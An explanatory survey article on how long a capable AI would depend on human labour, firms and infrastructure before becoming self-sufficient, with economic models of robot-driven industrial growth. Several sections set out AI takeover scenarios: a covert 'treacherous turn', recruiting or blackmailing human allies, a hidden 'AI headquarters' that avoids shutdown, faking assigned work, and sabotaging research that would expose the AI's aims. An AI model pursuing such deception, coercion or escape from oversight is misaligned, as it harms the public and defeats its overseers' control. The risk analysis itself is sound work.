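# How a capable AI could rely on human institutions before replacing them

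## What an AI needs from people, and what self-sufficiency means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that people build, power, repair and pay for. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI ask what would happen if such systems gained great power. An AI might pursue its own aims against its developers' wishes, or people might trust it with one decision after another until they had few left to make. Either way, the AI would start without its own factories, bank accounts or hands, and would have to use people's. The dependent phase is the period in which an AI relies on human labour and on markets, firms and cloud providers run by people.

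In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes roughly this starting position. The powerful AI he imagines has no body, but through a computer it can order materials, give people directions and operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment. These abilities depend on suppliers who ship the materials, workers who follow the directions and laboratories that own the equipment.

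### What today's systems draw on

People and their companies supply everything that a present-day AI system runs on.

- Chips come from a few specialised firms. NVIDIA and AMD design processors, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.
- Data centres house the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out capacity as cloud services, and so do smaller firms such as Crusoe. A single site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and it also needs cooling, water and optical links.
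- Power companies and grid operators provide electricity. The processors run at high load and need a continuous, reliable supply, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) explains. Power generation in turn uses water, and pumping and treating water uses power, a loop that *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026) traces.
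- Technicians do the repairs. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives homely examples in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra: somebody climbs the telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, and somebody moves through the crawl space to connect it. Robots would bring repair work of their own, since they need charging and maintenance too, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out.
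- Money comes from customers and investors. Amazon, for example, agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.
- Legal standing belongs to the people and companies that sign the leases, hold the accounts and own the servers.
- Physical labour runs through all of this, from mines and building sites to chip plants. Other human work goes into the data: *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the workers who curate and refine what the models learn from.

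Even this list understates the dependence, because every input has inputs of its own. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy, since someone also has to mine the ores and manage the logistics. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile, where, if the AI industry needs its output, a person has to be on hand to do whatever the machines cannot. Cotra guessed that roughly tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. She said she would like to see a detailed map of the whole production chain that counts the bodies, machines and power plants in it.

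*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the companies involved, using business relationships that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. It scores organisations by how far upstream they sit, meaning how much they supply to others compared with what they receive. Among suppliers of goods and services, TSMC ranked highest and government agencies ranked near the bottom. In chips and computing hardware, the best-connected tenth of companies held about 86 percent of the recorded ties, compared with 71 percent in data. These figures count reported relationships and ignore how much money changed hands. Because the search began from 36 developers of large models, coverage is probably thinner for distant suppliers such as quarries and power stations. The map also gives little information about how many workers each company needs, which is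 what Cotra most wants to know.

### Self-sufficient AI

The clearest definition of when the dependent phase ends comes from Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*. Tired of arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, she proposed a more concrete milestone. Suppose every human suddenly died, leaving behind a population of AI systems and the physical industry that sustains them (the chips, the plants that make the chips, the power supply, and the robots that build and maintain it all). The AI systems are self-sufficient if they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

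To be self-sufficient, AIs would at least have to keep themselves running, which is already demanding because transformers fail, cooling systems leak, and chips wear out. With hardware like today's, they would need large numbers of robots to maintain the power infrastructure and the buildings, and eventually to replace the equipment inside.

The AIs would then have to multiply. Software might be enough for a while, because they could compress themselves into smaller models and fit more copies onto the same chips, but Cotra expects those savings to run out. Further growth would require getting high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing buildings and power sources for the chips. Over a longer period, the AIs would have to find substitutes for materials they exhausted, cope with the heat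 and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what humans know, and that the hardware might end up unrecognisable.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but people had kept that job. If everyone died, the AI might not manage to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed, so it would not count as self-sufficient (though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out). She sees this as a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work about as fast as the technology permits. Anyone who expects slower automation will put the milestone later, even if they agree with her about the AI's abilities.

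The boundary of self-sufficiency will probably be blurry. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody can say how replaceable those people are. She also suggests weaker milestones that may matter more for policy, such as how many people a given AI population needs and whether they must be experts. An AI with enough knowledge might still need people for physical work but depend much less on their expertise, because it could direct people without special training moment by moment through cameras and earpieces.

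### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single point, and AI systems may take years to reach it. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three thresholds to describe progress toward it. Each depends on what would happen to output if the people in some sector of the economy were removed and the machines remained.

Her main example is farming. If farmers had to give up their tractors, combine harvesters and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. If the people vanished, the machines would sit idle and yields would fall by 100 percent. The two losses add up to more than the whole harvest because people and machines are complements, each making the other more productive. A sector can therefore depend heavily on machines that would produce nothing without people.

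Write *p* for the share of output that a sector would lose without its people, and *a* for the share it would lose without its AI systems or other machines. Cotra's thresholds are then:

- Adequacy: *p* drops below 100 percent. The machines can limp along alone, however badly.
- Parity: *a* exceeds *p*. Losing the machines would now hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: *p* falls below zero. Output would go up if the people left.

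Farming, with *p* at 100 percent, has not even reached adequacy. Chess is past supremacy, because a human working with a modern chess program can at best defer to it on every move. Parity always implies adequacy, since no sector can lose more than all of its output. At parity, people may still be better at many individual tasks, and a sector's output could fall substantially if it lost them.

Adequacy would be hard to observe because no company would hand its work over to machines that could only just do it. Cotra wrote that AI research seemed very close to adequacy, and that she would not be completely shocked to learn it had already passed that point.

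The thresholds could apply to any sector, but Cotra focuses on AI research and AI production, which she expects to set the pace for the others. AI research means designing better AI systems. AI production is the whole industry that makes and runs them, including chip plants, the firms that equip those plants, and power stations. She separates the two because an AI can do most research at a computer, given enough chips for experiments, while production also requires mining, electrical engineering, and robots or other machinery in many places. Cotra therefore expects research to cross the thresholds first and production to follow, as the improved AIs learn physical skills and people or machines build enough equipment for them to operate.

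If she is right about the order, AI systems will for a time do better research without human colleagues but still be unable to keep themselves running without people. Most of the disagreement about the dependent phase is about how long that period would last.

### Takeover and extinction

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's wishes, with or without killing anyone. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical work for them. But an AI that caused human extinction before it was self-sufficient would also bring about its own end.

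Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, started out more sceptical but arrived at a similar condition. His team asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025, he reported that it would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to support it. The last requirement covers a case that Cotra's reasoning leaves open. An AI indifferent to its own survival might not care that killing everyone would be suicide. Vermeer argues that it would fail anyway, because scattered survivors would remain after society began to collapse, and the AI would have to be still running to kill them.

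*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's reasoning that superintelligent AI will probably arrive before AI that can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would live. This is a good argument against extinction in the near term, but the AI's dependence on people would not prevent a takeover and would give most individuals little protection. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a scenario to the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 in which an AI first builds its own industrial base and then kills almost everyone. Robots, human loyalists or people the AI had enslaved could staff that base.

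In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt also put rough numbers on the difference. He guessed that if misaligned AIs (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be around 25 percent. He calls the topic very speculative. One reason he gives why an AI might kill fewer people is that it could want human allies for a transitional period, which corresponds to the dependent phase.

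Extinction could also come long after takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, argued that an AI in secure control would be in "no hurry". The economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also allows for a delay. It measures time from takeover and uses a hazard rate *m*(*t*), the risk of human extinction at each moment, so the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*). While an AI still needs people, the part of that hazard from deliberate extermination ought to be small. It could rise sharply once the AI no longer needs them, and by then people might have no means left to respond.

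### Buying help, extracting it and receiving it

An AI that still depends on people could buy what it needs, get it by deceiving or threatening them, or accept what they give it.

The most ordinary way for an AI to get what it needs from people is to pay for it. An AI that earned money could rent servers and hire workers as any firm does, and neither side need be worse off. Greenblatt excludes power gained this way from his definition of takeover, provided the AI largely keeps its side of the deals. But an honest deal between an AI and some people can still be ruinous for everyone else. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that one way AIs might recruit human allies is to promise sincerely that people who help them now will be treated better once AIs are in charge.

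Karnofsky's list also includes manipulation, deception and blackmail. The allies could rent servers and acquire land in their own names, and because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger or respond to it. Deceiving or coercing the millions of people who now keep the industry going would be very hard to hide, but Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

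People might also give an AI what it needs willingly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or feel pressure from competitors. Greenblatt's most plausible takeover story looks passive from the outside. The AIs behave well, diseases get cured, industry grows, and people keep building more computing capacity and more robots for them. But in his story the AIs are also sabotaging the research that would have exposed their real aims, so people are deceived about what they are supporting. People could give just as much to an AI that had no hidden aims.

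These routes would call for different responses. A seller can refuse a customer, and investigators can look for fraud or threats, but when people hand over power willingly, there may be no crime to find and no unwilling party to complain. Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. Whether that would help depends on how long the AI needs people and when during that time they have leverage, meaning the power to observe, slow or stop it by controlling something it needs.

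## The view that dependence would be brief

People who expect AI to become far better than humans at research give the shortest estimates of the dependent phase. They think such a superintelligence would start out using human infrastructure but soon invent a better way of making things, and would then no longer need anyone's factories, money or labour.

### Early versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an extreme example of brief dependence in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). His AI owns no equipment, so it orders materials online from commercial laboratories, which make them to its design and send them by courier. It uses the materials to build tools that build better tools, aiming for what he calls rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large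 scale. An AI with rapid infrastructure would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take about a week after the AI solved the main scientific problem in its way. A week would feel like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, and he thought the AI might use that time to find a quicker method, even if it was just a faster courier.

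He acknowledged that he was speculating, and argued that an AI would try another route if one was blocked. This makes the example hard to refute, because a DNA synthesis firm that screens its orders might stop this plan, but a cleverer mind could have others. For the same reason, the example is poor evidence that a week would be enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a longer sequence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide from the same year, his takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people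 at the outset to remove opposition.

Most of the AI's reliance on human institutions would fall in the covert stage, when it could earn money, steal hardware or persuade people to help. It would have good reason to behave well during this time. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an online extract from the book, Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. An AI that meant to begin by killing everyone would have to stay in the covert stage until it was self-sufficient.

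The covert stage could also last longer than the AI needs. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital entity that does not age might prefer patience and restraint. It might then keep using banks and cloud providers for years after it could manage without them. A long quiet period would not disprove the view that dependence would be brief, because that view is about how soon an AI could do without human institutions.

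### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book has an online supplement that answers objections. One entry, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, replies that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" for however long it took to develop something more advanced. They do not say how long that would be. Their case comes down to four premises:

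1. Copying is fast. People take decades to raise and train, but a trained AI can run on as many computers as are available. A population that humans would need centuries to produce could appear in minutes.
2. An AI can use existing machines. People have already built the computers, the industrial equipment and the supply chains, so it does not have to invent them.
3. Those machines can build the next ones. Today's robots could build better robot factories, and today's laboratories could make biotechnology for the AI, until it was completely self-sufficient.
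4. Superhuman research finds a shorter route to manufacturing. The AI works out how to make what it wants much faster than present industry can.

The first premise is the most secure, although copies need chips to run on, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that new computers arrive only "at the speed of industry". The second premise would still leave an AI needing people, because somebody has to load, supply and repair most existing machines. In support of the third, they point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and built an industrial civilisation, and that a superintelligence would be smarter and would start with our factories. This is a fair reason to think that an AI could do it too, but not that it would do it quickly, since humans took a very long time.

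How long the third step takes depends on how quickly the AI's own industry can double in size. Suppose it has to grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it can replace what people supply. The AI would then depend on people for another decade if each doubling takes a year, but for only ten weeks if each takes a week. The first three premises are consistent with either case, and only the fourth gives a reason to expect the shorter one.

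### Karnofsky's version without superintelligence

Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes reaches a similarly alarming conclusion by considering a large number of AIs, each no more capable than a skilled person working remotely. Using an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

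These figures assume that such an AI arrives around 2036, and they would be smaller if it arrived earlier. For comparison, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running in August 2025.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs would earn money through trading and research and spend it on more computers. People could switch the servers off, so the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without the risk of being shut down. Human allies could own it on paper. Alternatively, the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. If the headquarters grew strong enough, it could deter attack, as many fairly small countries do now.

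He thinks that keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger. If people limited human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computing power, a single escaped AI would have little competition for the rest. It could make a few copies of itself, recruit some allies and rent more servers as its earnings grew. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people running a trading business.

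Karnofsky keeps the first three premises and drops the fourth. His AIs do research, including on weapons, but as a very large number of capable scientists would, and he says it is hard to know how quickly they could develop new technology. Because he relies on many AIs rather than a single superintelligence, he also has to assume that they all coordinate against people, which he does for the sake of argument.

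Without the fourth premise, there is no particular reason for dependence to be brief. The headquarters would have to keep buying chips, machine tools and spare parts from human suppliers until its own factories could make them, which might take many years. Karnofsky argues that the AIs could win anyway. If he is right, long dependence would not by itself protect people, though it would give them more transactions to notice and more time to act.

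### Can research outrun experiments?

The main objection to the fourth premise is that inventing a new way of making things requires experiments, which take time and for now mostly happen in laboratories with human staff. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour.

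Computer scientists know this effect as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on thinking, and an AI thinks *s* times faster than people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

For the shopping trip, *f* is two thirds and *s* is 10, so the trip becomes 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would only make it three times faster. If a ten-year research programme contains one year of unavoidable waiting for results, an AI will need at least that year, however fast it thinks. For dependence to last only weeks, the AI would have to get rid of nearly all the waiting.

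Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI could cut much of the time spent on experiments. It might realise that old data already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. It could use its first experiments to build faster laboratory equipment. It could also skip some tests by designing a device that works whichever of its top ten guesses is right.

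People can already get a lot out of scarce data by thinking carefully. Engineers cannot easily fix a space probe after launch, so they design it with great care and pack it with instruments that they can put to new uses from the ground. Careful physicists could already see that general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before the theory was first tested on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919. But a new manufacturing process is harder to judge this way than a theory, because it has to work thousands of times in a row and can fail because of impurities or wear that nobody has measured yet.

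Their example of the Human Genome Project is closer to industrial research, and it gives mixed support. The organisers planned for fifteen years and $3 billion, and the scientists finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict this late speed-up, but it came after eleven years of work, and the whole project took only 13 percent less time than planned. A superintelligence might have found the better methods much sooner, but the example cannot show how much sooner.

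Large engineering projects seem to fit the fourth premise less well. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and new chip designs take years to reach the factory even though the industry has decades of practice. Some of that time is spent on budgets, approvals and people waiting for one another, and an AI might cut most of that part. The rest is spent on construction, testing and learning from faults. How much time an AI could save depends on the split between the two, which varies by technology.

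Adding researchers has not obviously made science faster either. Scholars publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, without a matching acceleration in scientific or economic progress. This counts more against Karnofsky's huge workforce of human-level AIs than against a mind that is better at research than any human. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a big gain in intelligence must bring a big gain in power. Human brains gave our species control of the planet, but the larger growth in brains before humans had no such effect. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not in control.

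In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) accepts that the techniques Yudkowsky and Soares describe could speed up research a great deal. But he doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic factories that copy themselves, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. The first superhuman AIs may well be only that smart. They could be capable enough to escape or gain influence but still need human industry while they, or their successors, worked on replacing it.

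Yudkowsky and Soares hold the fourth premise only tentatively. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another entry in the supplement, they call the invention of such manufacturing "mostly" a cognitive challenge and do not expect the testing to take very long, but they describe this as their best guess about a superintelligence. They add that early smarter-than-human AIs might not manage it, and that the guess "isn't critical" to the book because humanity would lose to a superintelligence anyway. That may be true of takeover, but if the guess is wrong, they have no other reason to think that the AI would soon stop needing people.

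Some writers accept much of this argument but expect physical work to cause a longer delay. The forum post *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* describes a version in which AI research accelerates first and a shortage of physical labour limits the rest of the economy. The AIs use the available labour as well as they can and make up for some of the shortage with simulations. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the institute Forethought, also take nanotechnology seriously, but as the last stage of an industrial build-up that begins with human workers.

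Estimates for particular technologies would help settle whether dependence would be brief, but there are hardly any. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's expectation that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. It objects that forecasters have thought a lot about how good AIs might become but very little about how hard such technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long building it would take.

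The only public example identified is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he found could double in size in a matter of weeks. That is fast enough to make a short dependent phase physically plausible, at least for energy, and the system does not depend on nanotechnology. But Binder assumed an economy that already had plenty of robot labour, so his result leaves out the time an AI would need to get those robots built, which would require human factories and workers.

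## The view that AI would build its own industry over several years

Some researchers who expect very capable AI think it would have to spend years building its own mines, power stations and robot factories, starting from the ones people run today. Davidson and Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since modelled the speed of the build-up in more detail. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the results for general readers, and a series of longer posts contains the calculations.

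### From human hands to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later and run more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI software. Office work produces plenty of data, while data on physical work are expensive to collect. Software can also be copied almost instantly, but a company that had just designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions of them.

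The explosion would begin with AI-directed human labour, physical work that people do on detailed, real-time instructions from an AI. The AI could guide workers through cameras and microphones, much as Cotra imagines, and could also use the recordings to redesign whole factories and coordinate many crews on a complicated project. This needs cleverer software but no new machines, so it could spread before capable robots exist. The AI might depend on more manual workers than ever during this stage, because office workers whose jobs it had taken would join them. Binder likewise thinks that people might crowd into factories during a robot boom.

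Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, and the summary of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this "within a few years". They multiply three factors:

- Better workers, about 2. US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies of output within single firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run firms, about 3. Top firms are roughly three times as productive as the mean, so good planning might pull the others up.
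- More manual workers, about 2, as people leave office jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. The factor for firms looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder cites official statistics on typical manufacturing industries, where a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI management could close only about a third of that gap. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 halves the product to 6, and counting only a third of the gap brings it below 5. The factors may also overlap, since the best workers probably cluster in the best firms. Factories that make several times as much will usually also need more steel and electricity, and better instructions can increase the supply of these only up to a point.

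Once people were working as efficiently as they could, demand for labour would shift to robots. People would keep the jobs they did relatively well, but their share of the work would shrink until robots were better at everything. A network of factories would copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. If the network included everything the AI ran on, the AI would no longer depend on human institutions.

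The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do compared with animals, so Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to keep shrinking the machines. Forethought's more recent podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to reach this stage early and so no longer need human industry, but in Davidson and Hadshar's account the AI would already have its own factories by then.

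*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, presents the industrial stage as a story. In the podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its authors, say they wanted to show month by month how the world might get from chatbots to AGI in 2027 and potentially to superintelligence in 2028. In the darker of its two endings, governments create special economic zones where AI-designed robot factories can go up without the usual permits, and companies convert car plants to make robots. People welcome these changes, and the AI kills them only after the robot economy has grown large enough to run without them. The story makes it easy to picture a long, friendly period in which the AI still depends on people, but its dates are forecasts, and the vivid detail does not make them more likely to be right.

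### How soon robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the robot stage by how long it would take to double the number of robots and similar machines in the world. The most recent doubling took six years. They use two methods to estimate how quickly the number could double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run the machines.

One estimate compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, it could pay for a copy of itself in a year. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) Davidson and Hadshar think much smarter management could cut this by a factor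 of two to four, so they estimate a year or less. They leave out the cost of human labour, roughly half of the total, because they think automated factories could make up for it by running day and night.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can rent space in an existing factory. Doubling the robot population would eventually require new factories, and an owner who now spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover it in one or two. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might halve it.

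Both methods are crude, and Davidson and Hadshar put the result at about a year in the main text but at "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. The comparison of factories with their output also treats manufacturing as if it could supply all its own needs, when it buys ore and electricity from industries that have to grow too.

The doubling time would shorten as production grew, because robots would become cheaper to build. In most industries for which they found data, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and they guess one to five times for robots. Halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate. If the first three doublings take a year each and the time halves after every three, nine doublings, a roughly 500-fold increase, would take about five and a quarter years instead of nine. They look to biology for a limit on how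 short the doubling time could get. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Such speeds matter for how powerful an AI could eventually become, but the AI would probably stop depending on human institutions during the slow early doublings.

### A model of the whole supply chain

Binder's calculation starts from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from each of the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining a dollar's worth of aluminium requires. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder uses US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and replaces every human worker with a robot, a share of a data centre, or both. He leaves all other production methods unchanged.

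The central quantity is the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. For example, suppose that each dollar of a single industry's yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, requires $1 of equipment and wears out 10 cents' worth of that equipment. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so the industry can grow at a rate of 0.5 a year and double in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

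With many industries, the same accounting needs matrices. Let *x* list the output of each industry. Let *A* hold the materials that each industry uses per dollar of output, *B* the equipment it needs, and *D* the equipment it must replace each year. If people consume nothing and the economy does not trade, output has just three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* (d*x*/d*t*).

On the fastest sustainable path, every industry grows at the same rate *g*, so d*x*/d*t* = *gx* and

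(*I* − *A* − *D*) *x* = *gBx*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Only one value of *g* goes with a mix in which every industry's output is positive, and that is the self-reproduction rate. The mix looks very different from today's economy. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the opening post of Binder's series, machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20.

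With free labour and today's use of equipment, *g* is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder then adds costs and delays. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years, and each row includes everything in the rows above it. Running equipment round the clock here still allows for repairs and other downtime.

| What the model includes | Equipment used as today | Equipment running round the clock |
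|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline result, that output could double in about a year, therefore applies to an economy that gives people almost nothing. Even doubling in three years would be extraordinarily fast. Today's economy grows slowly partly because new factories are of little use without new workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If workers could be manufactured too, it would remain worthwhile to build more factories.

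Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes that one costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour nearly every hour of the year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy still takes a year to double because the factories and power stations around the robot take much longer to pay for themselves. In the essay, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his own series, with costs ten times higher and equipment used as it is today, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

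Scarce minerals hardly slow growth in the model because mining is only about 1 percent of output and most ores are plentiful. Oil is the exception because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lower the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to around 0.5.

Better production methods could make up for this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder removes things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, and lets the economy build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also lets it return to some old methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be worthwhile if labour were nearly free. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time becomes four to eight months. He is confident about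 removing things like offices but less confident about the other changes, because nobody has worked out in detail how much cheaper engineers could make each machine.

### The slow start from today's economy

An AI would begin with an economy full of houses, shops and hospitals rather than machine builders. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change from today's mix of industries to the mix that grows fastest. In the model, a planner decides at every moment where to invest, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. The best plan is nearly always to build up the fastest-growing mix first, then switch at the end to producing whatever goods the planner ultimately wants. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the driver who takes a detour to reach the motorway.

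Machinery and metals can double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to grow because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the size of the economy. The table shows how many years that output takes to grow, counting the cost of robots and computing.

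| Energy output compared with today | Equipment used as today | Equipment running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that a new power station works the moment someone pays for it. An average delay of a few months lengthens the 2.4 years to about 4. If the delay is a full year and people save only 30 percent of output, the first doubling takes nearly 7 years. The estimates also assume that the planner makes no mistakes, though real investors would make many.

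Davidson and Hadshar hope that early robot makers could save time by taking over existing factories. Binder finds that this would save a few months at most. Most existing capital is either in use for things people need or, like housing, unsuitable for making machines.

In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if equipment runs round the clock. A robot that hardly ever stops can do the work of about four people on normal hours, so 20 million robots could replace about 80 million workers. That would probably cover the workforce that, by Cotra's guess, keeps today's AI systems running. Judging by headcount alone, an AI could replace those people roughly four years after full automation became possible. This is only a rough guide, because the AI industry would have grown in the meantime and many of the robots would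 be doing other work.

### Growth from a small seed

Before the full transition, Binder models a simpler case that bears directly on an AI that has to buy what it needs to become independent. A group of investors puts a fixed share of the economy's output into a separate autonomous sector, which makes goods, including its own machines, without human labour. The sector reinvests everything it makes.

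Let *K* be the sector's capital, *g* its self-reproduction rate, *Y* the yearly output (GDP) of the ordinary economy, and *f* the share of *Y* that outsiders invest in the sector each year. Its capital grows through its own reinvestment and through the money from outside:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*.

If the sector starts with nothing and *Y* stays constant, the solution is

*K*(*t*) = (*fY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

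Let *k* be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the sector produces as much as the ordinary economy, which happens when *K* = *kY*. Solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*f*).

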